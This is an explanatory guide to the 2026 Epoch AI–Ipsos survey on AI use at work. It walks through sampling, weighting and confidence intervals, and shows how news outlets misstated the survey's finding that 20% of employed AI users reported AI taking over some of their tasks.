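# How to read the 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey on AI taking over tasks at work

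## The survey and its main results

The Epoch AI/Ipsos National AI Usage Survey is a poll of 2,021 US adults about how they use artificial intelligence at home and at work. The polling company Ipsos carried out the interviews in early March 2026 with Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, and both published results in April. By far the most widely reported finding was that a fifth of the workers who were asked said AI now does part of the job they used to do themselves. News outlets reported this as one in five full-time workers, which is a larger claim than the survey supports.

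### Epoch AI and Ipsos

*Making sense of AI* traces Epoch AI back to 2021, when volunteers gathered data on machine-learning models. In 2022 they published a paper on trends in training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, and the paper's success led them to found Epoch AI. The organisation still keeps databases of models, chips and data centres. It also tests new models on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems.

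None of that work shows what people do with AI once they have it. AI tools reach hundreds of millions of people, but reliable data on who uses them and how "remains scarce", according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. Much of the existing data comes from companies and is incomplete. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), a review of the evidence on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives two examples. Traffic to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while the number of weekly users roughly tripled, probably in part because people had moved to the phone app, which web statistics do not capture. Counts of businesses that pay for AI subscriptions also miss employees who use free accounts without telling anyone.

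The only way to find those employees is to ask them. Epoch AI first did so in November and December 2025, when it polled 5,660 adults with another firm, Blue Rose Research (*Polling on AI usage*, 2025). Of the respondents who had used AI in the past week, 36% said they had used it to assist with work. Only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot.

Epoch AI worked with Ipsos on the March survey. Ipsos has a standing group of about 60,000 Americans, called KnowledgePanel, who answer surveys online (Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*).

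Epoch AI gets its money from donations and paid work, some of it for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $13.2 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and April 2024. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) lists Google and OpenAI as clients. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch AI told the benchmark's contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, has since called that a mistake. Such ties could bias a finding that AI is doing people's work, but they probably matter little here, because Ipsos ran the interviews and published the questions with the answers, and Epoch AI put the individual responses online, where anyone can recompute the percentages.

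### Publication and main results

Epoch AI dates the interviews to March 3–5 and Ipsos to March 3–6, but the difference doesn't matter. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), published on April 9, concentrates on people who use AI for work. Ipsos' press release, *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), followed on April 13 and is about AI use in general, with work covered last. The two publications give different figures for the same question about tasks, 27% and 20%. Both are correct because they describe different groups of people.

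The survey's figures refer to different groups of respondents. AI users are respondents who reported using an AI service in the past week. An AI service is a consumer product such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot or Claude. Employed AI users are AI users who have a job. Work users are employed AI users who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes.

Task replacement means a worker reports that AI now does part of the job the worker used to do, and task creation means a worker reports doing new tasks that would not have happened without AI. Epoch AI calls these "task automation" and "task augmentation". The table gives the main results and the number of respondents in each group, from the full tables in Ipsos (2026).

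| Result | Share | Base: the group of which it is a share |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI service in the past week | 50% | All adults (2,021) |
| Task replacement | 20% | Employed AI users (719) |
| Task creation | 15% | Employed AI users (719) |
| Task replacement | 27% | Work users (373) |
| Task creation | 21% | Work users (373) |

Work users made up 51% of employed AI users. If 27% of them reported task replacement, they account for about 14 of the 20 percentage points for all employed AI users. The other 6 points must come from employed people who used AI mostly for personal purposes, so roughly one in eight of them also said that AI had taken over part of their job.

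Neither figure is a share of full-time workers. Wilkins, in Futurism's *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, attributed the answer to "one in five full-time American workers", and HRreview's *One in five workers say AI has replaced parts of their job* also referred to 20% of full-time workers. In the Ipsos tables, the 20% is a share of people who had a job and had used AI in the past week. Describing them as full-time workers adds a condition about hours and omits the one about using AI. The omission matters more because Ipsos didn't ask the question of workers who hadn't used AI that week, and including them lowers the share to well below a fifth.

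### Basic survey terms

Every percentage is a share of some group, which pollsters call the base. Suppose half the households in a town own a car, and a fifth of those car-owning households got a parking ticket last year. Then a tenth of all households got one, and reporting the figure as "a fifth of households" would double it. This mistake is easy to make with surveys because pollsters ask follow-up questions only of the people they concern. *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, from the pollsters' professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), asks reporters to specify in the story when a finding comes from a subgroup.

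How people get into the sample matters as much as how many there are. Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel, by drawing addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file and inviting the people who live there. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* explains that nobody can join without an invitation. Households without internet access get a free device and a connection. This is an advantage in a survey about AI, since a poll of volunteers who found it on the web would probably overstate how many people use chatbots.

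The two Epoch AI polls show how much the choice of method can matter. The first, an online survey that Blue Rose Research adjusted to represent registered voters, found that 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used an AI tool in the past week. Three months later, the KnowledgePanel poll found that 50% of all adults had. The two polls probably reached different kinds of people or counted different things as AI, since AI use is unlikely to have fallen over the winter.

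Some kinds of people are more likely than others to ignore an invitation to a survey panel. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population. Suppose a school with equal numbers of girls and boys polls its pupils about lunch, and 60 girls and 40 boys reply. Each girl's answer then gets a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83, and each boy's a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. If 30 of the girls and 10 of the boys want more vegetarian meals, the raw result is 40% and the weighted result is 37.5%.

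Ipsos also weighted the responses by age, education, income and several other traits, mostly using Census Bureau figures. Weighting can only balance traits whose true distribution is known, and there is no census of enthusiasm for AI. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond than other people of the same age, education and income, the weighted results would still overrepresent them.

Even a perfectly drawn sample usually differs a little from the population. If you draw 100 marbles from a barrel in which half are red, you will seldom get exactly 50 red ones; 46 or 53 would be unsurprising. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a sample result, given this chance variation, and the margin of error is half its width. Ipsos gives a margin of 2.2 percentage points for results about all adults, so the interval for the 50% who used AI runs from about 48% to 52%. This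 is a 95% interval, which means that if pollsters drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share.

The graphs in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) show 90% intervals instead, which are narrower for the same data but miss the true value more often. Intervals also widen as the number of respondents falls, so the figures for employed AI users are less precise than the figure for all adults, and the figures for people who use AI for work are less precise still. The intervals measure only random sampling error, so they don't account for other problems, such as respondents misunderstanding the question.

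The last distinction, between a task and a job, probably causes more confusion than the others, though it isn't statistical. A job is a set of tasks. A receptionist, for example, answers the phone, greets visitors, keeps the diary and types up minutes. If software starts typing the minutes, the receptionist has one task fewer but still has a job. In Epoch AI's example of task replacement, which is about as small, an employee has AI summarise a document they would ordinarily have read.

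The March survey had no question about what happens to employees after AI takes over a task. They may go home earlier, read more documents, or eventually no longer be needed. The 20% also excludes anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for a new one, because only people with jobs got the question.

Epoch AI makes the same distinction. In July 2026 it ran another wave, or round, of the survey, this time among employed adults only. One in five of them said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Epoch AI's report on that wave, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), adds that the replacement of tasks "does not necessarily equal full worker displacement". The two findings are easy to confuse because both are 20%, but the July figure comes from a different question put to a different group.

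### Questions to put to the 20%

A careful reader would want to know several things before repeating a figure like this one. The first few are standard AAPOR advice to journalists, and the rest are specific to this survey.

1. Whom did Ipsos reach, and how far off could the answers be through chance alone?
2. What counted as using AI, and how much did people use it? One question typed into a chatbot during the week was enough to make someone an AI user.
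3. What did the questions about tasks say, word for word, and what might a worker have had in mind when answering yes?
4. What does 20% of employed AI users come to as a share of all workers?
5. How did news outlets word the result, and what did experts make of it?
6. What did Epoch AI find when it went back to American workers later in 2026?
7. Do other surveys of AI at work, with other questions and other samples, point the same way?
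8. If AI does take over tasks on this scale, what follows for the number of jobs?

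## Who was asked, and how precise the answers are

The 2,021 respondents had accepted an invitation to join Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, and Ipsos then picked them from its members for the March survey. Chance and people's willingness to take part affect both steps, and the effect of willingness is harder to measure.

### How people join the panel

Ipsos starts recruitment by sending a letter to a randomly chosen address. According to its methodology statement for another KnowledgePanel survey (Ipsos, 2026), it follows up with a reminder postcard, a second letter and, if it can match a phone number to the address, a call. Once a household accepts, Ipsos tries to recruit everyone in it aged 13 or over. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics*, the mailing includes $1 in cash, and homes without internet get a free tablet with a mobile data plan. Ipsos also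 writes to a larger share of the types of households that seldom join or soon drop out, such as those with young adults.

Most people still decline to take part. The US Federal Reserve uses the same panel for a yearly survey of household finances, and its *Description of the Survey* gives the rates for 2025. Of the people Ipsos contacted, 9.1% agreed to join. Of those, 62.4% became members by completing an opening questionnaire, and 73.2% of the members picked for the survey completed it. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall response rate of about 4%. Ipsos published no response rate for the March survey, but the rate was probably no higher, because that survey was open for three or four days and the Federal Reserve's for twelve.

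A low response rate makes a survey wrong only if the people who decline would have answered differently. Barlas and Thomas tested this for their employer, Ipsos, in *Who's Left Out?* (2021). They mailed a short questionnaire, under a different brand name, to 3,300 households that had not responded to the panel invitation, and 866 replied. These households were much like the recruited ones in income, education and home ownership, but two of the differences matter for a survey about AI at work. Among those who had not joined, 23% spent an hour or less online in a typical week, compared with 12% of recruits, and 49% worked full time, compared with 42%. The panel probably has too many people who are comfortable online and too few full-time workers. About three-quarters of the 3,300 households did not answer this questionnaire either, and they may differ more from the recruits.

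### What weighting corrects and what it can't

Ipsos adjusts for uneven recruitment twice. Before a survey, it compares the whole panel with census figures and gives members of underrepresented groups a higher chance of selection. Afterwards, it weights the answers. For the March survey, it used the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey to weight by age and gender, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan or rural location, education and household income. It also weighted by party identification and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

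The selection process had already mostly balanced the sample, so the weights made only small corrections. Ipsos reports a design effect of 1.02, which means weighting made the variance of the results 2% larger than in a simple random sample of the same size.

In March, Ipsos weighted the results by both past vote and more detailed party categories, because supporters of one party may be less willing to answer surveys than supporters of another. Coopersmith and colleagues tested several versions of such political weights by comparing KnowledgePanel results with official statistics on housing, cars, health and volunteering. The average error was between 2.1 and 2.4 percentage points. Adding either past vote or the more detailed party categories did no harm, but adding both may have increased the error slightly.

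That is a difference of a few tenths of a point. The average error is more important. With samples of about 1,800 to 2,500 people, chance alone would produce an average error of less than one point. The rest of the error must come from who joins the panels and who answers, or from differences between the panel surveys and the official ones, and a margin of error doesn't include any of that.

Errors could well be larger for technology than for cars or volunteering. In the summer of 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, compared two probability-based panels with the National Health Interview Survey, a large government survey. In the government survey, 73% of adults used some kind of health information technology, compared with 86% and 84% on the panels, even after the panel companies had applied their own weights. Some of the gap may arise because people answer differently on a screen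 than to an interviewer, but the Federal Reserve also warns that people who complete online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other adults.

If the same is true of AI, the 50% figure for adults who reported using it in the past week is too high. The 20% figure is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers only people who already use AI. It would still be too high if AI users on the panel rely on AI more than AI users outside it do.

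The March survey also left out people who can't answer in English, because Ipsos ran it only in that language. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts about 3,700 Spanish-language members among 61,000 active ones. Weighting gives Hispanic respondents the right share of the total, but it uses those who answer in English to represent those who can't. In the survey described in its methodology statement, Ipsos also weighted Hispanic respondents by their main language, but it did not do so in March. The March data therefore can't show whether AI has taken over tasks at the same rate for Spanish-speaking workers who can't answer in English.

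### Why not use volunteers?

Many online polls use panels of volunteers, which pollsters call opt-in panels, to avoid the cost of recruiting by post. This is a problem for a survey about AI because volunteers tend to like new things. Ipsos' account of its panel cites 2011 research in which members of opt-in panels were more likely than the general population to say they try new products before other people do. Ipsos sells access to a panel recruited by post, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the result is unsurprising.

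False answers are a less obvious problem. In February 2022 the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked volunteers whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Such people, whom Pew calls bogus respondents, rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. They often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because pollsters look for people in those groups. In a 2023 Pew comparison, the errors in opt-in polls were nearly twice as large for these groups as for the general population.

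Much of the difference between opt-in and invitation-only panels comes from how much a fraudster could earn from them. Pew Research Center calculates that a fraudster with five AI-run accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in polls. A member of Pew's invitation-only panel has one account and could earn about $22 a month. KnowledgePanel members likewise can't sign up again under another name, and they completed an average of 1.6 surveys a month in 2025.

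Bogus respondents are hard to screen out. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes a test of three screening methods. One of them, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it also removed genuine respondents.

### Checks on the answers

Invited respondents can be careless too, so the March survey included two checks. In one, Epoch AI asked people who said they had used Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity a follow-up question about how they had reached the service. Companies build these services into other products, so a person might tick Gemini after only seeing an AI summary above Google search results.

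Not everyone who had used an AI service seems to have been asked the follow-up question about it. About 21% of the sample, or some 420 people, said they had used Gemini, but Ipsos' tables show only 264 people in the base of the Gemini follow-up. Ipsos may have asked each person about only one service, which would fit the counts for the other products. The follow-up answers apparently did not change who counted as an AI user, since the 1,032 AI users are 51% of the sample, about the same as the share who ticked at least one service.

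The other check was an invented service, "Clarity AI", which the questionnaire listed among the real products without marking it as invented. In a later analysis of how many people use Claude, Epoch AI calls Clarity AI "fictitious" and says it excluded anyone who claimed to have used the service or, in the March 3–5 survey, to subscribe to it. Epoch AI used a similar name, "Clarity by Axiom AI", in its 2025 questionnaire, *Polling the Public on AI Usage*.

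In Ipsos' tables, 25 people (1.2% of the sample) claimed to have a paid subscription to Clarity AI, and most of them said an employer or school paid for it. Epoch AI also removed 25 people in total, so everyone who claimed to have used the service must also have claimed a subscription. Some may have confused the name with that of another product.

The true share of careless respondents is probably higher than 1.2%, since a careless person could have given the right answer by luck. The subscription question had four options, two of which meant yes. If careless people chose at random, half would have passed the check, and there would have been about 50 careless people in total, or 2.5% of the sample.

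This much noise has only a limited effect on the 20% figure. About 144 of the 719 employed AI users said that AI now did part of their job. Even if all 25 people who claimed an imaginary subscription were among those 144, removing them would leave 119 out of 694, or 17%. Some of the 25 probably had no job or answered no, so the effect would be smaller. Careless answers can distort figures for rare behaviour more. Only 3% of adults, about 60 people, reported using Claude, so 25 false answers could distort that figure badly. They don't seem to have done so, because Epoch AI's estimate without the 25 is also 3.0%.

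### How far chance could move the results

Ipsos' margin of 2.2 points applies to a result near 50% among all 2,021 respondents. Pollsters get it by multiplying the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, by 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.02 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2021}} \approx 0.022$$

The 1.02 is the design effect. For the 20%, the same calculation uses 0.2 × 0.8 instead of 0.5 × 0.5 and 719 instead of 2,021, giving a margin of 3.0 points. So if Ipsos could ask every employed AI user, the share reporting task replacement would plausibly be between 17% and 23%.

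Epoch AI uses a different formula, the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the weighted share of respondents who gave the answer, written as a decimal. The multiplier *z* sets the confidence level and is 1.645 for 90%. The plus sign gives the upper end of the interval and the minus sign the lower end.

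The remaining symbol, *n*, is the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision as the actual, unequally weighted sample. Epoch AI calculates it with a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish, in which *w* is each respondent's weight:

$$n = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, *n* is the number of respondents. In the earlier school example, 60 girls had a weight of 0.83 and 40 boys a weight of 1.25. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 104, so *n* is about 96 for the 100 pupils.

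For the 20%, dividing 719 by the design effect of 1.02 gives an *n* of about 705. The formula then proceeds as follows:

- *z*² is 2.706, so *z*²/*n* is 0.0038 and the divisor in front of the bracket is 1.0038.
- The first two terms in the bracket add up to 0.2 + 0.0019 = 0.2019.
- The square root is 0.0151, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.0249.
- The lower end is (0.2019 − 0.0249)/1.0038 = 0.176, and the upper end is (0.2019 + 0.0249)/1.0038 = 0.226.

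So the 90% interval is 17.6% to 22.6%. Epoch AI's interval may differ by a fraction of a point, because Epoch AI removes the invalid responses and calculates *n* from the weights of the people in each group. Ipsos rounds its percentages, so a reported "20%" could be anything from 19.5% to 20.5%.

The next table applies the Wilson formula to four results at both levels of confidence, assuming the same design effect for every group.

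| Result | Base | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI service: 50% | All adults (2,021) | 48.2–51.8% | 47.8–52.2% |
| Task replacement: 20% | Employed AI users (719) | 17.6–22.6% | 17.2–23.1% |
| Task creation: 15% | Employed AI users (719) | 12.9–17.3% | 12.6–17.8% |
| Task replacement: 27% | Work users (373) | 23.4–31.0% | 22.7–31.8% |

Epoch AI's 90% interval and Ipsos' 95% margin are based on the same interviews and differ only in confidence level, so the narrower Epoch AI interval can look more precise than it is. Mixing the two is especially misleading in comparisons over time, because a change between waves can look real with narrow intervals and doubtful with wide ones. Multiplying the half-width of a 90% interval by 1.19 gives roughly the 95% half-width.

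The same 719 people answered the questions about task replacement and task creation, so overlapping intervals can't show whether replacement was more common than creation, and that comparison needs its own test.

### Dates and corrections

A mistake in the first version of Ipsos' tables could cause more confusion than the one-day disagreement over when the interviews ended. The first page had the March dates, but in the method note at the end Ipsos dated the poll to April 3–6. The current version has the March dates in both places. Epoch AI and Ipsos also ran another wave on April 3–5, with 1,020 different respondents, so someone with the old file could easily mistake the March wave for the April one.

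On August 14, 2026, Epoch AI revised its March dataset to use Wilson intervals. It had calculated intervals by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard error, which can give impossible results in small groups. If one person in a group of 50 gives some answer, for example, the old method produces a 90% interval from about −1% to 5%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 8.5%. The interval for the 20% figure changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and Epoch AI listed no changes to the percentages themselves.

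In the same revision, Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns from the file of individual responses. Anyone who downloads the file now can still recompute the 20%, but can't check whether the people included in it were mostly programmers or office staff, for example.

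## How much people used AI, and what they used it for

Respondents were classed as AI users if they ticked at least one product under the question "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" Ipsos' questionnaire didn't define "AI service" or set a minimum amount of use, so people had to decide for themselves whether reading something an AI had written counted as using it. By October 2026 Epoch AI was telling respondents at the start that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

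### Services and access routes

ChatGPT was the most popular service, and 31% of adults had used it that week. Google Gemini followed with 21%, Microsoft Copilot with 11%, Meta AI with 8% and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, with 5%. Claude had 3% and Perplexity, an AI search engine, had 2%. The shares add up to more than 50% because people could tick several services, and the average AI user ticked about 1.7.

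About 19% of adults had used some other service but not ChatGPT. The 50% figure is uncertain mostly because of this group, some of whom may have come across AI only inside another product. The table shows the answers to Ipsos' follow-up question about access for three of the services.

| Route | Gemini (264 people) | Copilot (184) | Meta AI (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own website or app | 39% | 42% | 21% |
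| A feature inside another of the company's products | 32% | 61% | 55% |
| An AI summary or answer while searching | 47% | 23% | 40% |

Someone who takes the second route, for example by having Copilot shorten a letter in Word, has used AI on purpose, and possibly for work. The third route doesn't require a choice, because Google puts its summaries above the search results whether or not anyone wants them.

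Between 21% and 47% of Gemini users had only seen a summary. The upper limit is the 47% who chose that answer, some of whom may also have used Gemini by another route, since people could give more than one answer and the total, including "not sure" and "other", is 126%. The lower limit is 21% because all the other answers add up to 79%, so at least 21% of users had no other route.

Those limits apply only to the 264 people who got the question. If Ipsos asked each person about just one service, the 264 probably include too many people who used only Gemini. Those people may also be more casual users, which would make 47% a little too high for all Gemini users.

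If everyone who reported seeing an AI summary had done nothing else with AI that week, excluding them would lower the 50% to about 34% of adults. Gemini would account for about 10 points of the drop (47% of 21%), Meta AI for 3 and Copilot for 2.5. Grok could add a little more, but Ipsos didn't publish how people accessed it because fewer than 100 people got the question. The real drop would be much smaller, since many people who saw a summary had also opened the app or used ChatGPT.

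Another of the survey's questions helps to estimate how many people used AI deliberately. Of the AI users, 75% said they had at some time typed a question or prompt, which is about 38% of all adults. That figure leaves out people who only talk to a chatbot aloud or click a Copilot button in Word, but it includes people who typed a prompt months ago and only read summaries in March. The share of adults who deliberately used AI that week was probably between 40% and 50%. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), from Edison Research at SSRS, reports that weekly chatbot use was 52% in February, which also suggests that people who only read summaries are a small part of the 50% counted as AI users.

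Ipsos' method must also have missed many people who read Gemini's summaries in Google results. Only about 10% of adults ticked Gemini and, going by the follow-up, had seen these summaries. Far more Americans must have seen one in a week of searching, but most presumably didn't think of it as using Gemini, so two people who had read the same summary could easily have given different answers.

A loose definition of use raises the 50% figure but probably lowers the 20% for task replacement. Employed people who had only read a summary were still counted in the percentage for that question, and most would have answered no. If 100 of the 719 employed AI users were in this group and all answered no, excluding them would raise the figure to 23% (144 of 619).

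The services' users also differ in household income. Epoch AI (2026) compared them by combining the March survey with two more waves, from mid-March and early April. About half of all US adults live in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 80% of Claude users, 64% of Copilot users, 60% of ChatGPT users and 37% of Meta AI users. Office jobs may explain part of Copilot's figure, and Meta AI comes free with apps that people of all incomes use.

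Results for the smaller services are uncertain. Claude's share rose from 3.0% to 4.4% in the ten days between the first two waves and was 4.3% in the third. Epoch AI tested whether this was a real upward trend and got a p-value of 0.0448, just below the usual limit of 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a rise at least this clear about 4.5% of the time. Epoch AI also ran the test on the other services, and in ten such tests there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Epoch AI reports that Claude's rise would not pass after correcting for this, but argues that the correction is unnecessary because it had chosen the Claude test in advance.

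### How often and how heavily

Most AI users didn't use it much. In the past week, 34% had used it on one day, 49% on two to five days and 16% on six or seven. On the day they used it most, 62% said they used it "a little", meaning for one or two quick tasks. Another 32% said they used it several times, and 6% said they used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily.

Since that question was about the heaviest day, even someone in the 62% who used AI on five days did at most about ten quick tasks that week. Ipsos did not publish how the two answers overlap, but most of the people who used AI on only one day were probably also in the 62%. So for up to a third of AI users, a whole week's use may have been one or two quick tasks.

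About 8% of all adults used AI nearly every day, and 3% relied on it heavily on at least one day. The 8% figure is out of date. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that near-daily use had reached 19% by August in the same series of polls.

The answers about heavy use also help interpret the 20% figure. About 144 workers reported task replacement, but only about 62 AI users, with or without a job, had relied on AI heavily on any day that week. Even if all 62 were among the 144, the other 82 (57%) would have been light or moderate users. So most of the workers who reported task replacement were not using AI all day.

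This doesn't prove the tasks were small, because one request can replace an afternoon of work if it produces, say, a first draft of a long report. People also differ in what they call heavy use, and they were recalling a whole week.

### What people had ever used it for

Looking things up was by far the most common purpose. The table gives Ipsos' results for all nine purposes. The last column converts them into shares of all adults, on the basis that half of adults used AI.

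| Purpose | Share of AI users (1,032) | Minimum share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information or getting recommendations | 80% | 40% |
| Writing or editing text | 59% | 30% |
| Advice or learning | 55% | 28% |
| Brainstorming | 53% | 27% |
| Creating or editing images | 44% | 22% |
| Summarising or analysing a long document or webpage | 41% | 21% |
| Technical work, such as maths, data analysis or programming | 37% | 19% |
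| Personal reflection or chatting for fun | 26% | 13% |
| Friendship or companionship | 10% | 5% |

Only people who had used AI in the past week were asked this question, but it began "Have you ever used an AI service", so the figures include uses from years earlier. Someone who had ChatGPT write a wedding speech in 2023, and in March 2026 only used AI to look up a recipe, counts toward the 59% for writing.

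The last column gives minimums because some people who used no AI that week had surely used it before, and Ipsos didn't ask them what for. The first row is still consistent with Pew Research Center (2026), which found in February that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information.

An "ever" question shows how many people have tried something, not how often they do it. In the heading of its press release, Ipsos called information and productivity the "leading use cases". More people have tried AI for these than for anything else, but they may not account for the most time spent. A few people who talk to a chatbot every evening could spend more time with AI than a much larger group who look something up once a week. The 10% for companionship includes anyone who tried it once out of curiosity, so the share who regularly use AI for company is probably lower.

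The list also mixes work with private life. "Technical work" covers checking a child's maths homework as well as programming for a living, and "writing or editing text" could mean a sales report or a message to a landlord. So neither the 59% nor the 37% shows which tasks AI had taken over in people's jobs.

### Use at work and who paid for it

Ipsos asked the 719 employed AI users how they had divided their use in the past week between work and private life. Of these, 46% had used AI mostly for personal purposes, 26% mostly for work and 25% about equally for both. The last two groups, 51% in total, are the work users and make up about 18% of everyone surveyed.

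The question was about the share of a person's AI use that was for work, not the amount. Someone who asked a chatbot a single question all week, about a spreadsheet formula at the office, counts as a work user, while someone who used it at the office every day but even more at home does not. Ipsos' release describes the 51% as people who use AI "at least partly for work purposes", but that would also fit many of the people left out because they used it mostly for personal purposes. The share of employed AI users who did any work with it was therefore probably higher than 51%.

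Ipsos found that 50% of people who used AI for work used only their own subscription or no subscription at all, which the survey combined into one answer. Another 33% used a service that their employer provided or paid for, and 11% used both kinds. In Epoch AI's late 2025 poll, 18% of AI users weren't sure whether their job gave them access to a chatbot. Some people in both surveys may have had access through work without knowing it.

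Access can also go unused. In March, 15% of adults said they had a paid Copilot subscription, either their own or from an employer or school, but only 11% had used Copilot in the past week. Even if every Copilot user was a subscriber, more than a quarter of subscribers hadn't used it that week. The answer option included Copilot "as part of Microsoft 365", which includes Word and Excel, so many people probably had it without choosing it. ChatGPT, by contrast, had more users than subscribers. 31% of adults had used it and only about 7% had a subscription, so at least three-quarters of its users were on the free version.

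Employed AI users with paid access were more likely to use AI for work. Epoch AI found that 38% of those on free versions were work users, compared with 58% of those who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% of those who had one from an employer.

The last group is probably a little broader than that description. Only work users got the question about AI provided by an employer, so Epoch AI couldn't have used it to work out what share of a group were work users. It must have used the general question about subscriptions, which included the option of one "my employer or school pays for". The group would therefore include an employee who also studies and has Copilot through a university. The general question was also about access rather than use, so the group would include someone who has Copilot at the office but only uses free ChatGPT at home.

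Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the pattern. Employers may be buying subscriptions and giving staff a tool they would not otherwise have used. Copilot is the most common paid service among both work users and other employed AI users, probably because many workplaces already have Microsoft 365. Alternatively, workers may use a free version for their jobs until it becomes too limited, then pay for a better one or ask their employer to.

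There is some evidence for each. Half of work users have no subscription from their employer, so people don't need one to start. Many users also run into limits: in Ipsos' tables, 34% of AI users had to wait before sending more messages at least once or twice a month, and 39% were prompted that often to upgrade to a paid plan. Those figures include people who already pay, and Ipsos did not ask whether anyone had subscribed as a result. Many Copilot subscriptions go unused, which fits the first explanation better, since workers who had asked for a subscription would presumably use it.

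The type of job could also produce the same pattern, even if neither explanation is right. Programmers, for example, probably have more uses for AI at work and employers more willing to pay for it.

To separate these explanations, Epoch AI would need to know whether each person's subscription or use at work came first. It interviewed each respondent once and did not ask when or why they had subscribed. In July, Epoch AI (2026) did ask what type of plan people mostly used for each service at work, which links the subscription to the work but does not show which came first. A company could get a clearer answer by giving subscriptions to a random half of its staff and comparing the two halves a few months later. The answer matters for forecasts because use at work should jump when companies buy subscriptions if employers drive the pattern, but much of the increase will have happened before then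 if workers drive it.

At least one news article, CoinGeek's *AI adoption rises*, misreports the 38% as the share of employed AI users who used free tools for work and personal tasks. The figure is the share of people on free versions who used AI for those purposes, so it doesn't show how many people were on free versions.

### "One in 12 Americans" and AI agents

A similar mistake made the use of AI agents look about twice as common as it was. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as finding and booking a flight, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only answer questions about flights. In Ipsos' tables, 9% of AI users had ever used "an AI system that autonomously completed tasks". AI users were half of all adults, so between 4% and 5% of adults had used such a system.

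In NBC News' *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, Renan Araujo, who directs programs at a nonprofit called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, claimed that "One in 12 Americans has used an autonomous AI agent." One in 12 is about 8%, which NBC News gave as the share of AI users, but Araujo applied it to all Americans. The US has about 270 million adults, so this raises the number of people who have used an agent from roughly 12 million to more than 22 million. Ipsos' figure for AI users is slightly higher, at 9%, probably because Epoch AI had removed the 25 invalid responses.

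Araujo's claim that one in 12 of all adults had used an agent is very unlikely to be right, even by accident. Ipsos did not ask people who had used no AI that week whether they had used an agent, and some of them may have tried one earlier. But for the claim to be true, agent use would have to be about as common among them as among people who had used AI that week.

In its own description of the result, NBC News correctly gave the 8% as a share of AI users but wrongly reported that they had used an agent "in the past week". Ipsos had asked whether they had ever used one, so Araujo's "has used" was right on that point.

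Even with the right base and period, the figure is shaky, because only about 90 people said they had used an agent and Ipsos didn't explain the term beyond the short description in the answer option. Some may have counted a chatbot that searched the web for them, although web search was a separate option on the same list and 48% of AI users ticked it. Other respondents may have used an agent inside another product without recognising it as one.

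## What workers said about tasks taken over and tasks added

Ipsos asked the 719 employed AI users two questions about changes at work. For task replacement, it asked whether an AI service "now does for you" any "parts of your job that you used to do yourself". For task creation, it asked whether they had started doing "new tasks at work that you wouldn't have done without AI services".

| Answer | Task replacement | Task creation |
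|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 15% |
| No | 74% | 79% |
| Not sure | 6% | 6% |

Among 719 people, 20% is about 144, 15% is about 108 and 6% is about 43. Most employed AI users reported neither kind of change, since at most 35% (20% plus 15%) can have answered yes to either question.

Workers can answer the question about replaced tasks more easily, because they only have to remember what they used to do. To say whether AI created a new task, they have to imagine their job without AI. A shop manager who has started making posters with ChatGPT might otherwise have learned to use design software or never made posters at all, and could reasonably answer either way.

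The words "used to do yourself" exclude tasks that AI took over before a worker joined. If a team has had AI write its minutes since 2024, someone who joined in 2025 never wrote them and should answer no. As AI becomes more common, more workers will be in this position, so the share reporting task replacement could fall even while AI does more of the work.

Neither question specified a time period. A worker who handed over a task in 2023 counts the same as one who did so the week before the interview, so the 20% is not a yearly rate.

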